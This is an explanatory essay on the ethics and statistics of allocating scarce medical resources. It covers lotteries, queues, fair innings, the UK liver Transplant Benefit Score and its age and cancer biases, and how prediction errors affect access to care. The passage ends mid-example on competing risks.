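The best-known argument against adding up different people's losses is *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) by the American philosopher John Taurek. He imagines having enough of a drug to save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who each need a fifth. Most people would save the five because five deaths seem worse than one. Taurek asks whom they are worse for, since each person who dies loses only their own life and nobody loses five. He accepts adding for objects, because their value to their owner adds up, but he thinks a person's death matters chiefly because of what that person loses. If all six were strangers to him, he would flip a coin to give each a 50% chance, and he would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five.

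One reply is that people would not choose the coin toss in advance. If the six did not know who would need the whole dose, each would have a five in six chance of living if the rule were to save the five, compared with one in two under the coin toss. But this reply is weaker for someone who already knows which group they are in, such as a person born with a disease that worsens their prognosis.

Taurek's argument also supports P less than it first seems to. One organ saves one person, so choosing between P and Q does not require adding up losses across people. Taurek compares what each individual stands to lose, and he allows that a large enough difference could decide the choice. He would reject the ten-organ totals, but he could still prefer Q, who stands to lose far more years than P.

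The British philosopher John Broome supports lotteries in some cases but still considers how many people can be saved. Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that, in Broome's theory, a claim is a reason to give someone a good because it is owed to that person, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one organ, the only way to treat them perfectly equally is to give it to neither. A lottery is the next fairest option because it gives them equal chances. But fairness can give way to other considerations. *Kamm on fairness* (Broome, 1998) argues that a coin toss is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, and that you should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness.

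Broome's theory matters most when differences between patients are small. Two equally needy patients should each have a 50% chance. If one becomes slightly less needy, a strict ranking cuts that patient's chance to zero, which Broome finds implausible. Rankings by predicted survival routinely do this, even though models of survival after a transplant often cannot predict which of two similar patients will live longer.

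Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, replies that claims are rarely exactly equal. He argues that doctors who can reliably identify the stronger claim should act on it, and that using a lottery does not relieve them of responsibility for the result. This is convincing when the differences are large, but when they are small, a lottery sacrifices very little benefit because the patients would gain nearly the same amount.

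### Waiting time

A queue requires no predictions, and the dates when patients joined it are easy to check. Its defenders argue that people who have already waited have borne a burden that newcomers have not, and that a queue protects patients whom others would otherwise keep overtaking. A queue also works a little like a lottery, because when somebody falls ill is largely a matter of luck.

A queue favours people whose disease progresses slowly over people who cannot wait, which is one reason the United States stopped relying on it for livers and lungs. It also favours people who reach a specialist early, which Fumagalli notes tends to help the well-off. Since 2014, American kidney allocation has reduced this advantage by counting waiting time from the start of dialysis, even for patients who join the list later.

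### Years already lived

Ranking by benefit counts only the years ahead, but in 1997 the health economist Alan Williams argued that the years a person has already had should count too. On his "fair innings" argument, everyone is entitled to a normal span of life in reasonable health, perhaps seventy years. Williams proposed giving more weight to health gains for people who can expect less than a normal lifetime and less to gains for people who can expect more, without a cutoff at seventy.

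Suppose a 25-year-old with cystic fibrosis and a 65-year-old would both die soon without a transplant, which would give the younger patient 10 more years and the older patient 12. Ranking by benefit favours the 65-year-old, but fair innings favours the 25-year-old, because that patient would die at about 35 even with the transplant, while the other has already lived to 65. Choosing the younger patient means two fewer years of life gained. Both approaches usually favour the young, but fair innings also helps young people with poor prospects, whom ranking by benefit disadvantages.

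Critics call this age discrimination. Defenders answer that everyone grows old, so a rule that favours the young can still treat whole lives equally. Piller traces the disagreement to what patients have a claim to. The young have the stronger claim if it is to a reasonably long life, but age makes no difference if it is to medical treatment.

In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) assess eight principles and conclude that none is enough alone. Their "complete lives system" combines five: priority to younger people, prognosis (years of life saved), saving the most lives, lotteries, and priority to people who are useful in an emergency, such as vaccine makers. It leaves out waiting time, helping the sickest first, and rewarding past service. The system gives the highest priority to people between about 15 and 40. Infants rank lower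 because, unlike adolescents, they have not received years of education and care that an early death would waste.

Predicted survival is therefore one factor in the scheme, but the scheme has no formula for weighing it against age, so two hospitals could both follow it and choose different patients. Critics also objected that the scheme discriminates against children. In *Standing By Our Principles* (2010), Persad and colleagues replied that these critics would also put adolescents ahead of infants, but for a different reason.

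### Disability and life expectancy

Many disabilities and chronic illnesses shorten life, so ranking patients by years gained tends to put people with these conditions behind healthier patients, even if treatment would work equally well for both. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because the illness first shortens a person's life and then makes others less willing to save it. Supporters of the ranking reply that it counts each year equally. Their opponents think that equality means counting each person equally, and that someone with ten years left has as much to lose as someone with forty, because each would lose the rest of their life.

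The dispute became urgent when American states planned how to ration ventilators in 2020. Culotta (2022), in *Understanding the Distributive Equity Framework for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources*, describes three cases that the federal health department's civil rights office resolved in 2020. Alabama's plan allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities or dementia. After a disability organisation complained, the state agreed in April to drop these provisions and its age cutoffs, and the office closed the case without finding the state liable. Pennsylvania removed rules that automatically lowered the priority of people with particular disabilities. In June, Tennessee removed exclusions for people with advanced neuromuscular disease, metastatic cancer, brain injury or dementia.

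These changes replaced blanket rules with individual assessments. But an accurate individual prediction can also put a disabled person last in line for treatment. That December, the National Academy of Medicine and nine other organisations, with advice from the civil rights office, issued guidance that went further. Under it, hospitals could consider a patient's chance of dying before discharge or very soon after, but not long-term life expectancy or quality of life.

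The usual objection to such limits is that they save fewer lives or years of life. Suppose two patients, R and S, will both die without the same ventilator. R has a chronic illness and a 65% chance of surviving with the ventilator, and would then live eight years. S has a 60% chance and would then live forty years. The guidance favours R, while a ranking by years gained favours S.

| Over 100 such choices | Lives saved | Years of life gained |
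|---|---|---|
| Always choose patients like R | 65 | 520 |
| Always choose patients like S | 60 | 2,400 |

The limit loses 1,880 years of life but saves five lives. Anyone who objects to that loss must first decide whether to count lives or years, because ranking by years saves fewer lives. Still, the loss of years is very large. Culotta quotes the doctors Douglas White and Bernard Lo, who think many people would favour a patient who stands to lose forty years over one whose chronic illness will probably be fatal within a few. She argues that states can fairly consider life expectancy alongside need.

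### Lotteries weighted by benefit

A weighted lottery lets predicted survival change a patient's chances without settling the result. For P and Q, it works as follows:

1. Estimate how many years each would gain: 1.3 for P and 7 for Q.
2. Add the gains together, which gives 8.3.
3. Divide each patient's gain by the total. P gets a 16% chance and Q an 84% chance.
4. Draw a random number from 1 to 100. P gets the organ if it is 16 or below, and otherwise Q does.

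| Rule | P's chance | Average years gained per organ |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by benefit | 0% | 7.0 |
| Weighted lottery | 16% | 6.1 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 4.2 |
| Ranking by urgency | 100% | 1.3 |

The weighted lottery loses 0.9 years per organ compared with ranking by benefit. In this example, even a coin toss loses fewer years than ranking by urgency, which many transplant systems already accept.

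If two patients would gain a and b years and a is larger, the average loss is b(a − b)/(a + b) years. For gains of 5 and 4.8 years, this is about five weeks. The loss is never more than about 17% of the larger gain with two patients, but it can be much greater in a large pool. If one patient like Q competes with nine like P, the average gain falls to 3.4 years, less than half the gain from choosing Q.

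The philosopher Brad Hooker objects to weighted lotteries when claims are very unequal. If one patient needs a medicine to survive and another needs it to save a little finger, he sees nothing unfair in giving it to the first. Piller argues that Broome's theory also implies that the first patient should get it, because the risk of neglecting a much stronger claim outweighs the fairness of giving the weaker one a chance. Weighted lotteries are therefore best suited to patients with similar expected benefit.

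In 2020 the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center used a weighted lottery to allocate remdesivir, a scarce Covid drug. Essential workers and people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods had a higher chance of receiving it, and patients whom doctors expected to die within a year had a lower chance.

### Reserved places

A reserve system splits the supply into parts and uses a different rule for each. Tennessee's 2020 vaccine plan, for example, set aside 10% of doses for vulnerable areas. The economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver proposed reserve systems for medical rationing during the pandemic. With a reserve system, planners don't have to decide how many years of life a given disadvantage is worth, as they do with a single points score.

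Suppose a programme has ten places. Eight applicants from group 1 would gain 20, 19, 17, 16, 14, 13, 12 and 11 years. Five from group 2, which has had worse access to care, would gain 18, 15, 8, 7 and 6. If the programme ranks applicants by years gained, it admits all eight from group 1 and the top two from group 2. The programme then reserves three places for group 2 and leaves seven open to everyone.

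If it fills the reserved places first, they go to the three people in group 2 who would gain 18, 15 and 8 years, and the seven open places then go to group 1. If it fills the open places first, the top two people in group 2 get open places on their scores, and the reserved places go to the other three.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking alone | 8 | 2 | 155 |
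| Reserved places filled first | 7 | 3 | 152 |
| Open places filled first | 5 | 5 | 140 |

Reserving the same three places reduces total predicted survival by either three years or fifteen, depending on whether those places are filled first or last. Filling them first guarantees the group a minimum, while filling them last adds to what its members would have won anyway. Reserving two places and filling them first would have changed nothing, because group 2 already had two. A health system that announces only the size of a reserve therefore leaves out much of the policy.

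### What people prefer

Surveys suggest that people care about more than one of these aims. In *Fairness preferences over allocation of scarce medical resources*, Yang, Melkonyan and Safra (2025) asked 301 people between 2020 and 2022 about allocating treatment between two patients of different ages. They found that 63% gave priority to the younger patient, 20% to the older one, and 17% preferred equal chances. They conclude that the public supports weighted lotteries. The preference for younger patients is harder to interpret, since either a concern for benefit or a concern for fair innings could explain it.

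*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared people's choices between kidney patients with those of nine AI language models. The people came from earlier studies and had no specified medical training, according to *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), an account published by Pennsylvania State University. The study therefore does not show how doctors would choose, although Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) presented it as a comparison with human doctors.

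People and models nearly always agreed when one patient was better placed in every respect. In cases designed to divide opinion, the models gave more weight to expected years gained, and people gave more to waiting time. In a separate set of 14 choices, people picked the less popular patient in 17% of their answers, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models in the main comparison. When the researchers offered a coin flip as a third option, people chose it far more often than the models did.

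Part of this contrast comes from comparing many people with repeated answers from one model. One person asked the same question sixty times might also answer consistently. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a health system might well consult one model repeatedly, and would then apply one view to every patient. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Training models on human decisions helped only partly. After training on 3,960 choices made by 132 people, the best of four smaller models predicted 77% of those people's other choices, up from 58%. The models also learned to choose the coin flip, but in more than 60% of the cases where they chose it, the person had picked a patient.

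## Which outcome to predict, and over how many years

A survival model can be accurate for every group of patients and still put one group at a disadvantage because of what it is chosen to predict. To rank patients by benefit, a health system must choose what counts as a benefit and how many years ahead to count it. The British liver scheme counts survival over five years. This tends to give older adults priority over younger ones who are just as ill, although the younger ones may have decades more to gain.

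### How the British liver score works

Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe the system that Britain used until 2018. Livers went to transplant centres by area, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ allocation, began offering livers from donors after brain death to named patients on one national list. Most adults on the list now compete by Transplant Benefit Score. When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates the score in four steps:

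1. It selects the patients who have a compatible blood group and weigh within 20 kg of the donor.
2. A Cox model predicts how many days of the next five years each patient would live without a transplant, using facts such as age, diagnosis and blood tests.
3. Another Cox model predicts how many days of the five years after a transplant the patient would live with this particular liver. It also uses facts about the donor, such as age and diabetes, so a patient's score changes from one liver to the next.
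4. The computer subtracts the first prediction from the second. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

Patients with liver cancer have their own pair of models, so there are four in all. The current rules, in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), list 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor.

Descriptions of the score disagree about what it measures. The British Liver Trust describes it as the difference between a patient's chances of being alive in five years with and without a transplant, as does *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients*, a critical essay by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues. But NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a set of slides from just before the launch, defines it as the area between the two survival curves over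 five years, which is the difference in expected time alive over that period. The slides' three worked examples score about 690, 304 and 764, which make sense as days but not as percentages.

The distinction matters for very sick patients. Suppose that without a transplant, one patient would die next week and another in four years. Neither would reach five years, so a score based only on the chance of surviving that long would rate their need as equal. Under the actual score, the first patient's benefit is almost four years greater than the second's.

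### What a five-year horizon leaves out

In an invented example, an older and a younger patient are waiting for the same liver. Over the next five years, the older patient can expect to live 1.0 year without it and 4.3 years with it. The younger one can expect to live 3.0 years without it and 4.7 years with it. The older patient gains 3.3 years, for a score of about 1,200, and the younger one gains 1.7 years, for a score of about 620. Over their whole lives, though, the older patient would gain 10 years and the younger one 30.

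| Years counted | Older patient gains | Younger patient gains | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 | Older |
| 10 | 6.5 | 5.2 | Older |
| 15 | 8.5 | 9.4 | Younger |
| Whole lifetime | 10 | 30 | Younger |

All of these predictions are correct by assumption, so a more accurate model would not help the younger patient. A patient's score cannot exceed five years minus their expected survival without a transplant, which limits the younger patient to two years. To overtake the older patient, the younger one would have to become so ill that their expected survival without a transplant fell from 3.0 years to less than 1.4.

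Extending the horizon to ten years would not change the patients' order in this example. Without a transplant, the older patient would almost certainly be dead by year six, so nearly all the time a transplant lets them live in years six to ten counts as a gain. The younger patient might survive some of those years without a transplant, and most of their gain comes after year ten.

Counting all the years patients are expected to live would also disadvantage some groups. Older patients would rarely outrank younger ones, and people with chronic illnesses would fall behind too, the same concern behind the American guidance on ventilators in 2020. A short horizon could therefore be a deliberate compromise between saving more years of life and treating patients equally.

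The British cap had a different reason. Narayanan and colleagues quote an explanation that data for five years were "readily available" and data for longer periods were not. They also quote a patient group that warned in 2015, three years before the launch, that the cap would underestimate the gain for young adults. They note that the developers' 2024 paper lists the cap as a limitation but doesn't mention its effect on the young.

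A lack of data makes it hard to predict survival over more years. NHS Blood and Transplant's 2021 methods paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, explains that few patients are still waiting after two years, because by then most have received a transplant, died or left the list. Even the existing five-year predictions of survival without a transplant therefore rest on little evidence after the second year. But most of the years missing from the younger patient's score come after a transplant, and hospitals can follow recipients for decades.

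The short horizon also makes the score mostly a measure of urgency, as it did for the American lung score of 2005. Narayanan and colleagues point out that about 85% of recipients survive five years, so most patients can expect to live about 4.5 of those years after a transplant.

### Deaths on the waiting list

Before choosing the score, NHS Blood and Transplant simulated four ways of allocating 629 livers among 1,287 patients, using records from 2013.

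| Rule | Patients who died or became too ill | Expected years of life, all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in force at the time | 93 | 4,581 |
| Utility (longest survival after transplant) | 95 | 4,779 |
| Need (shortest survival without transplant) | 48 | 5,187 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

Ranking by benefit came out best, and the slides present this as a case for using it. But ranking by need alone prevented just as many deaths and produced 606 of the 681 extra years of life. The other 75 years come to about three weeks per patient. The survival models stop at five years, so the simulation could not have shown any loss of life after that.

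Allen and colleagues found that in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplant did not get worse. Survival measured from the day a patient joined the list improved. According to the review *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, Britain has chosen to judge any national scheme by this measure. Under this measure, a scheme cannot look successful just because it lets the sickest patients die before transplant.

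NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, allows a longer comparison. The table combines the review's yearly figures for adults on the non-emergency list. The two-year figures cover patients who joined the list by March 2016 in the first row and by September 2023 in the last.

| When patients joined the list | Died or became too ill within one year | Within two years | Had a transplant within one year |
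|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 to March 2017 (old rules) | 11% | 13% | 67% |
| March 2018 to March 2020 | 7% | 9% | 72% |
| March 2020 to March 2021 (pandemic) | 12% | 14% | 61% |
| March 2021 to September 2024 | 9% | 12% | 60% |

Much of the early improvement has gone, and the two-year figure is now close to what it was under the old rules. But slightly fewer patients die or become too ill for a transplant than before 2018, even though those who join the list today are less likely to get one within a year. This suggests the livers are going to people who need them soon. One-year survival after transplant has not changed significantly.

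It is much harder to say how much of this is due to counting benefit, because national sharing began on the same day as the score. Under the old rules, a liver could go to a moderately ill patient nearby while a dying patient in another city waited. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the new scheme saves lives because it shares livers nationally and measures need better than the old score did. In the 2013 simulation, ranking by need did nearly as well as ranking by benefit, which fits that view. A national list ranked by need might therefore have saved about as many people, although nobody has tried one in Britain.

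### Younger patients

In 2024 researchers published a test of how age affects the score. They used the records of 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002, and filled in other details with realistic artificial data. They measured how severe each patient's disease was with UKELD, a British counterpart to MELD based on blood tests. A patient normally needs a UKELD of at least 49 to join the transplant waiting list.

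| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older and younger patients were equally ill by both UKELD and MELD, but the older patients' allocation scores were nearly twice as high. Almost all of the difference comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer even when their disease was too mild for the waiting list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very severe disease. The American and Eurotransplant systems, which rank by MELD, did not favour either age group.

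Some of this gap may be real. An older person may well die sooner than a younger one with the same blood results. After the scheme began, more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, and death rates on the list became equal across age groups. Anyone who thinks livers should go to the patients in most danger has reason to call that a success. But the gap in predicted survival is very large for patients with equally severe disease, and the researchers warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may have made the predictions inaccurate.

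If the model overestimates the risk to older patients, better data would help younger patients. If its predictions are right, younger patients lose out because of the five-year cap, and only changing what the score counts would help them.

A *Financial Times* investigation brought the issue to the public in November 2023, as Narayanan and colleagues recount. The investigation followed the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, who found out by accident that a score would decide her priority. Her liver doctors knew little about the score and could not override it, and she could not appeal. When she asked the health service to explain it, she was repeatedly told that she would not understand. She worked out how her age affected her score by using a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who has studied the scheme.

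The Edinburgh study found that many younger patients faced a much higher bar for priority, but it did not find that all of them were unable to reach it. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, overstated the problem when he told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough however ill they were. In the national scheme's first year, 49 of the 96 patients aged 17 to 29 on the list received one of its livers, a similar share to patients in their sixties. Some of those livers will have reached them by other routes, such as a fast track for livers that other centres have declined.

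### Cancer patients and the 2022 recalculation

Patients with liver cancer also lost out, but for a different reason. Narayanan and colleagues describe a finding that the score predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. Because longer predicted survival without a transplant means a lower score, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years.

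This was a prediction error, and the 2021 methods paper shows how a small technical decision could produce it. The models included the year each patient joined the list, but the data ended in 2012. For patients who joined later, such as in 2018, the developers used the hazard from the earliest year available. For patients without cancer, that was 2006, which had the highest hazard in the data, nearly five times that of 2009. For patients with cancer, it was 2009, when the hazard was about half that of 2010. The score therefore used an unusually high-risk year for new patients without cancer and an unusually low-risk year for those with cancer.

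These swings from year to year were probably mostly chance, because few patients died while waiting and the estimates were very uncertain. The cancer model used only 660 patients. Yet the swings had a large effect on who came first. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the companion results paper, reports simulations that varied the reference year and the set of patients. Patients with cancer made up 21% of the waiting list. They came first for between 2% and 24% of livers, depending on these choices, compared with 5% under the score then in use.

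In a letter to *The Lancet*, cited in a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, Raj and colleagues defended the score's treatment of cancer. They argued that young people with cancer often have fairly stable livers, and that they do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This might justify low priority for some of these patients, but it doesn't explain why adding cancer to the same medical record should lengthen a person's predicted life. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, an American study, used one model for both groups instead of two. It found that, without a transplant, patients with cancer died sooner on average than patients without cancer.

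The commenter also pointed out that the old system used a statistical formula too, that MELD has its own problems with cancer, and that the new score had reduced deaths. These are good arguments against going back to judging each case by hand, but weaker ones for this particular formula, since a formula without its faults might have reduced deaths just as much.

The scheme's monitors had noticed the problem early. In November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group, which oversees the rules, agreed to set up a team to work on it. The team recommended fitting the models to newer data and grouping the years together. It also replaced the unreliable survival curves for the waiting list with curves estimated from published research. The recalculated score took effect in October 2022.

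In simulations, the recommended version put cancer patients first for 15% of livers. These patients are older on average, so giving them more livers left fewer for younger patients. The results paper compares where livers went in 2018–19 with where they would have gone under the recommended version.

| Age | Share who received a liver in 2018–19 | Share under the recalculated score (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
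| 17–29 | 51% | 39% |
| 30–39 | 39% | 38% |
| 40–49 | 38% | 31% |
| 50–59 | 45% | 41% |
| 60–69 | 55% | 63% |

Part of the difference arises because a simulated liver always goes to a patient near the top of the ranking, while real hospitals often decline offers. But the team acknowledged that older patients would receive more livers. The developers may not have realised how severe the effect of age was, as Narayanan and colleagues suggest, but by 2021 they knew that the correction would shift livers in the same direction.

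The team rejected some versions of the score because they put too few cancer patients first, and others because they put too many, compared with their share of the waiting list. The version it chose had almost the same number of simulated deaths as the existing score, 48 against 49, but produced about 5% fewer expected years of life. So although the score was meant to maximise years of life, the team also judged it by whether cancer patients got roughly their share.

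Even after the recalculation, being in hospital reduced the predicted hazard by 45% in the recommended model for patients without cancer, even though inpatients are generally sicker than people who can wait at home. The most likely explanation is censoring, because the old rules gave livers quickly to very sick inpatients. The developers had tried to correct for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who kept waiting, but the correction was evidently incomplete. In May 2023 NHS Blood and Transplant set the effect of being in hospital to zero.

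### The patient charities and the review

Patients want more from a transplant than survival. Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC) scars the bile ducts, and doctors typically diagnose it in people in their twenties or thirties. It can cause years of exhaustion and repeated infections without killing the patient. In 2018–19, only one of the 111 PSC patients on the transplant list died or became too ill for a transplant, compared with 5% of all patients. A score that counts only survival will therefore rank many PSC patients low, even if its predictions are perfect.

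Seven patient organisations made this case in April 2025 in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). One patient, who had waited over three years and had to give up work, wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing." The charities accepted that fewer people were dying on the list. They asked NHS Blood and Transplant to include quality of life in the score, reconsider the weight given to age, and count years of life beyond the five-year cap now that more data existed. They also wanted the formula made public and checked by independent experts.

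The scheme already makes an exception for patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, whose survival doesn't reflect how much they suffer. They are on a separate list, ranked by waiting time. For each liver that reaches this stage, the computer randomly picks which list gets it. The separate list's chance was 3% at launch and is now 10%, roughly its share of new patients.

NHS Blood and Transplant had begun a formal review of the whole scheme, and presented draft recommendations in September 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response, describes the main ones:

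- A score based on need would replace the benefit score. It would include quality of life and medical facts that UKELD leaves out.
- The new score would not use age as an unadjusted variable.
- Patients would have a way to appeal against their priority, and anyone could use a public calculator to work out a score.
- Patients with cancer and variant syndromes would join a single system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses.

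Ranking patients by need instead of benefit would be a smaller change than it sounds, because the five-year cap already makes the benefit score mostly a measure of need. For younger patients, how the score handles age matters more. UKELD was the same for both age groups in the Edinburgh study, so a ranking close to UKELD would remove most of younger patients' disadvantage. It could also reverse the progress in equalising death rates, if older patients die sooner at the same level of disease. A score based on need still would not count the decades that a young recipient might gain.

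Adding quality of life would address the charities' strongest complaint, but PSC Support agrees with the review that there is not yet a validated way to measure it for this purpose. Appeals and extra points also carry a risk, as the exceptions in the American heart system show. A British appeals panel would need to be stricter than the American review boards, or patients with persistent doctors could gain an advantage.

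PSC Support welcomed the proposals but asked that livers from donors whose hearts have stopped stay outside the national ranking until the new system had proved fair. This arrangement lets doctors give those livers to patients who do badly under the score, and the charity called them a lifeline. It was also deeply concerned that some agreed changes to the current scheme had waited more than five years.

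The review is now complete. In the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 and January 2026, Manas (2025) announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work to implement it. Rowe, a liver specialist in Leeds, was on the team that recalculated the score. He also co-wrote the Edinburgh study and a letter to *The Lancet* criticising the score's treatment of cancer. The allocation rules that took effect in October 2025 still ranked patients by the benefit score.

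### When cost stands in for need

The best-known case of accurately predicting the wrong outcome comes from American hospitals. Many run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and easier appointments. To choose the patients, they use commercial software that predicts the cost of each person's medical care in the coming year. Costs are easy to find in insurance records, and care for sick people usually costs more.

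In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product at a large teaching hospital. They compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their later costs and with their health. The hospital automatically selected patients with the top 3% of scores for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

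When the software gave Black and white patients the same score, they went on to have roughly the same healthcare costs, so the score satisfied sufficiency for cost. But it fell far short of sufficiency for health. Among patients at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

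The reason is that about $1,800 less a year is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and time off work, as well as mistrust and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. The software did not use race, but it correctly predicted that these patients would receive less care, and the hospital then gave them lower priority for extra care.

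To measure the effect on access, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in its top 3% were Black. When it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses, 26.7% were. The software's maker then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. The maker and the researchers tried a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. It reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients who had the same score, by 84%.

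Even a count of chronic illnesses is an imperfect measure of need, because it includes only diagnosed illnesses. Black patients who see doctors less often will have more undiagnosed disease, so a model that predicts this count may still underestimate how ill they are.

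## How unequal accuracy becomes unequal access

A health system can choose the right outcome to predict and still disadvantage a group of patients, because its model may predict that outcome less accurately for them than for others. The effect on access to care depends on what kind of mistake the model makes and how many treatment places are available.

### One queue, two groups

Suppose a programme has 20 places and gives them to the people with the highest predicted risk of dying within a year, using a lottery to break ties. There are 100 candidates, 50 in group A and 50 in group B. In each group, 20 people have a 40% risk and 30 have a 10% risk. If the model is accurate, the 40 high-risk people all have the same chance of a place, so each group can expect ten.

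Now suppose the model understates every risk in group B by 30%. B's high-risk members score 28% and its low-risk members score 7%. B's members are still in the right order relative to each other, so the C-index within each group does not change. But all 20 high-risk members of A now rank above everyone in B, so they get every place.

Another model might give every member of B the group's average risk, 22%, because it can't distinguish between them. Its predictions for B are correct on average, and they even satisfy sufficiency, because 22% of the people with that score die. But A's high-risk members have a predicted risk of 40%, so they again get all 20 places.

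| Places | Accurate model | Model that understates B's risks by 30% | Model that gives everyone in B 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A 10, B 10 | A 20, B 0 | A 20, B 0 |
| 40 | A 20, B 20 | A 20, B 20 | A 20, B 20 |
| 70 | A 35, B 35 | A 50, B 20 | A 20, B 50 |

With 70 places, the averaging model favours B instead. A's high-risk members still come first, but all 50 members of B rank ahead of A's low-risk members, who get no places. The understating model still favours A, because A's low-risk members score 10% and B's score 7%.

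With 40 places, each group gets 20 under all three models. The understating model gives them all to high-risk people. But under the averaging model, a lottery decides who in B gets a place, so on average only eight of B's 20 places go to its high-risk members. Someone who checked only how many places each group received would miss this. With 20 places, every place goes to a person with a 40% risk but B gets none, so someone who checked only whether care was reaching high-risk people would miss that B was left out.

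A group loses most when places are scarce and the model fails to identify its highest-risk members, but a group whose members all look average can gain when places are plentiful. The example exaggerates the effect of small errors because so many people in it share exactly the same risk. Understating B's risks by 1% would do as much damage as understating them by 30%. Scores in a real queue vary more, so a small error affects only people near the cut-off. Still, Wang and colleagues warn that a model can look fair within each group while systematically favouring one group over another, so they developed a C-index that compares patients across groups.

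The harm also depends on whether high-risk or low-risk patients get priority. A programme for people at high risk passes over those whose risk the model understates. American plans for rationing ventilators instead put the patients most likely to survive first, so a group loses out if the model overstates its risk of death.

### Where unequal accuracy comes from

A model can be less accurate for one group because few of the patients in its data came from that group. Its weights will then mostly fit the larger group, even if they suit the smaller one badly. Giving the smaller group its own weights may not help, because estimates from a few patients are unreliable. Statisticians often deal with this by pulling uncertain predictions towards the average, which can produce something like the averaging model.

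*Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (Sarkar, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested three scores on 166,751 American intensive-care admissions. About 70% of the patients in the data behind two of the scores, APACHE IVa and OASIS, were white. Neither score was consistently worse at ranking patients by risk in any one group, but both predicted too many deaths, especially among Black patients. APACHE IVa predicted 100 deaths for every 76 that occurred among white patients and for every 67 among Black patients. A shortage of data can't fully explain this pattern, because Asian patients were also a minority in the data, yet OASIS's predictions were closest to the actual number of deaths for them, with 95 deaths for every 100 predicted.

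Predictions can also be wrong because a measurement means different things in different groups. Black patients, for example, have higher average creatinine, the kidney marker in MELD, than white patients whose kidneys work equally well. (Whether kidney equations should use race to correct for this is a separate dispute.) Missing tests can also cause errors, because many intensive-care scores count a missing result as normal. A group whose doctors order fewer tests will then look healthier than it is.

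Unequal follow-up can hide deaths. Suppose 40 of 100 people in group B die within a year, but 12 of them lose their insurance and leave the records shortly before they die. A model that counts these 12 as survivors will estimate the risk at 28%, the same error as in the example above. Treating them as censored raises the estimate to at most 32%, because it assumes they were no more likely to die than the people who stayed. If nobody in group A loses insurance this way, the model will be accurate for A but underestimate the risk for B.

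Past treatment can hide risk too. Suppose a disease kills 40% of untreated patients within a year and 20% of treated ones. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B were treated in the past, the recorded death rates will be 24% in A and 36% in B, although the disease is equally dangerous in both. A programme for high-risk people would then favour B. But a triage plan that prioritises likely survivors would favour A, so patients in B would be more likely to be denied care because a smaller share of their group was treated in the past.

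### Deaths from other causes

A subtler source of error is how models handle people who die of a cause other than the one being predicted. A patient who dies of cancer can no longer have a heart attack, so statisticians call the cancer death a competing risk. Many models of heart disease treat such a patient as censored, as if the heart attack might still happen after the records end.

Here are two invented groups of 100 people. To keep the arithmetic simple, all deaths from other causes happen before any of the heart attacks.

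| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Die of another cause first | 40 | 10 |
| Have a heart attack, out of those left | 12 of 60 | 18 of 90 |
| True share who have a heart attack | 12% | 18% |
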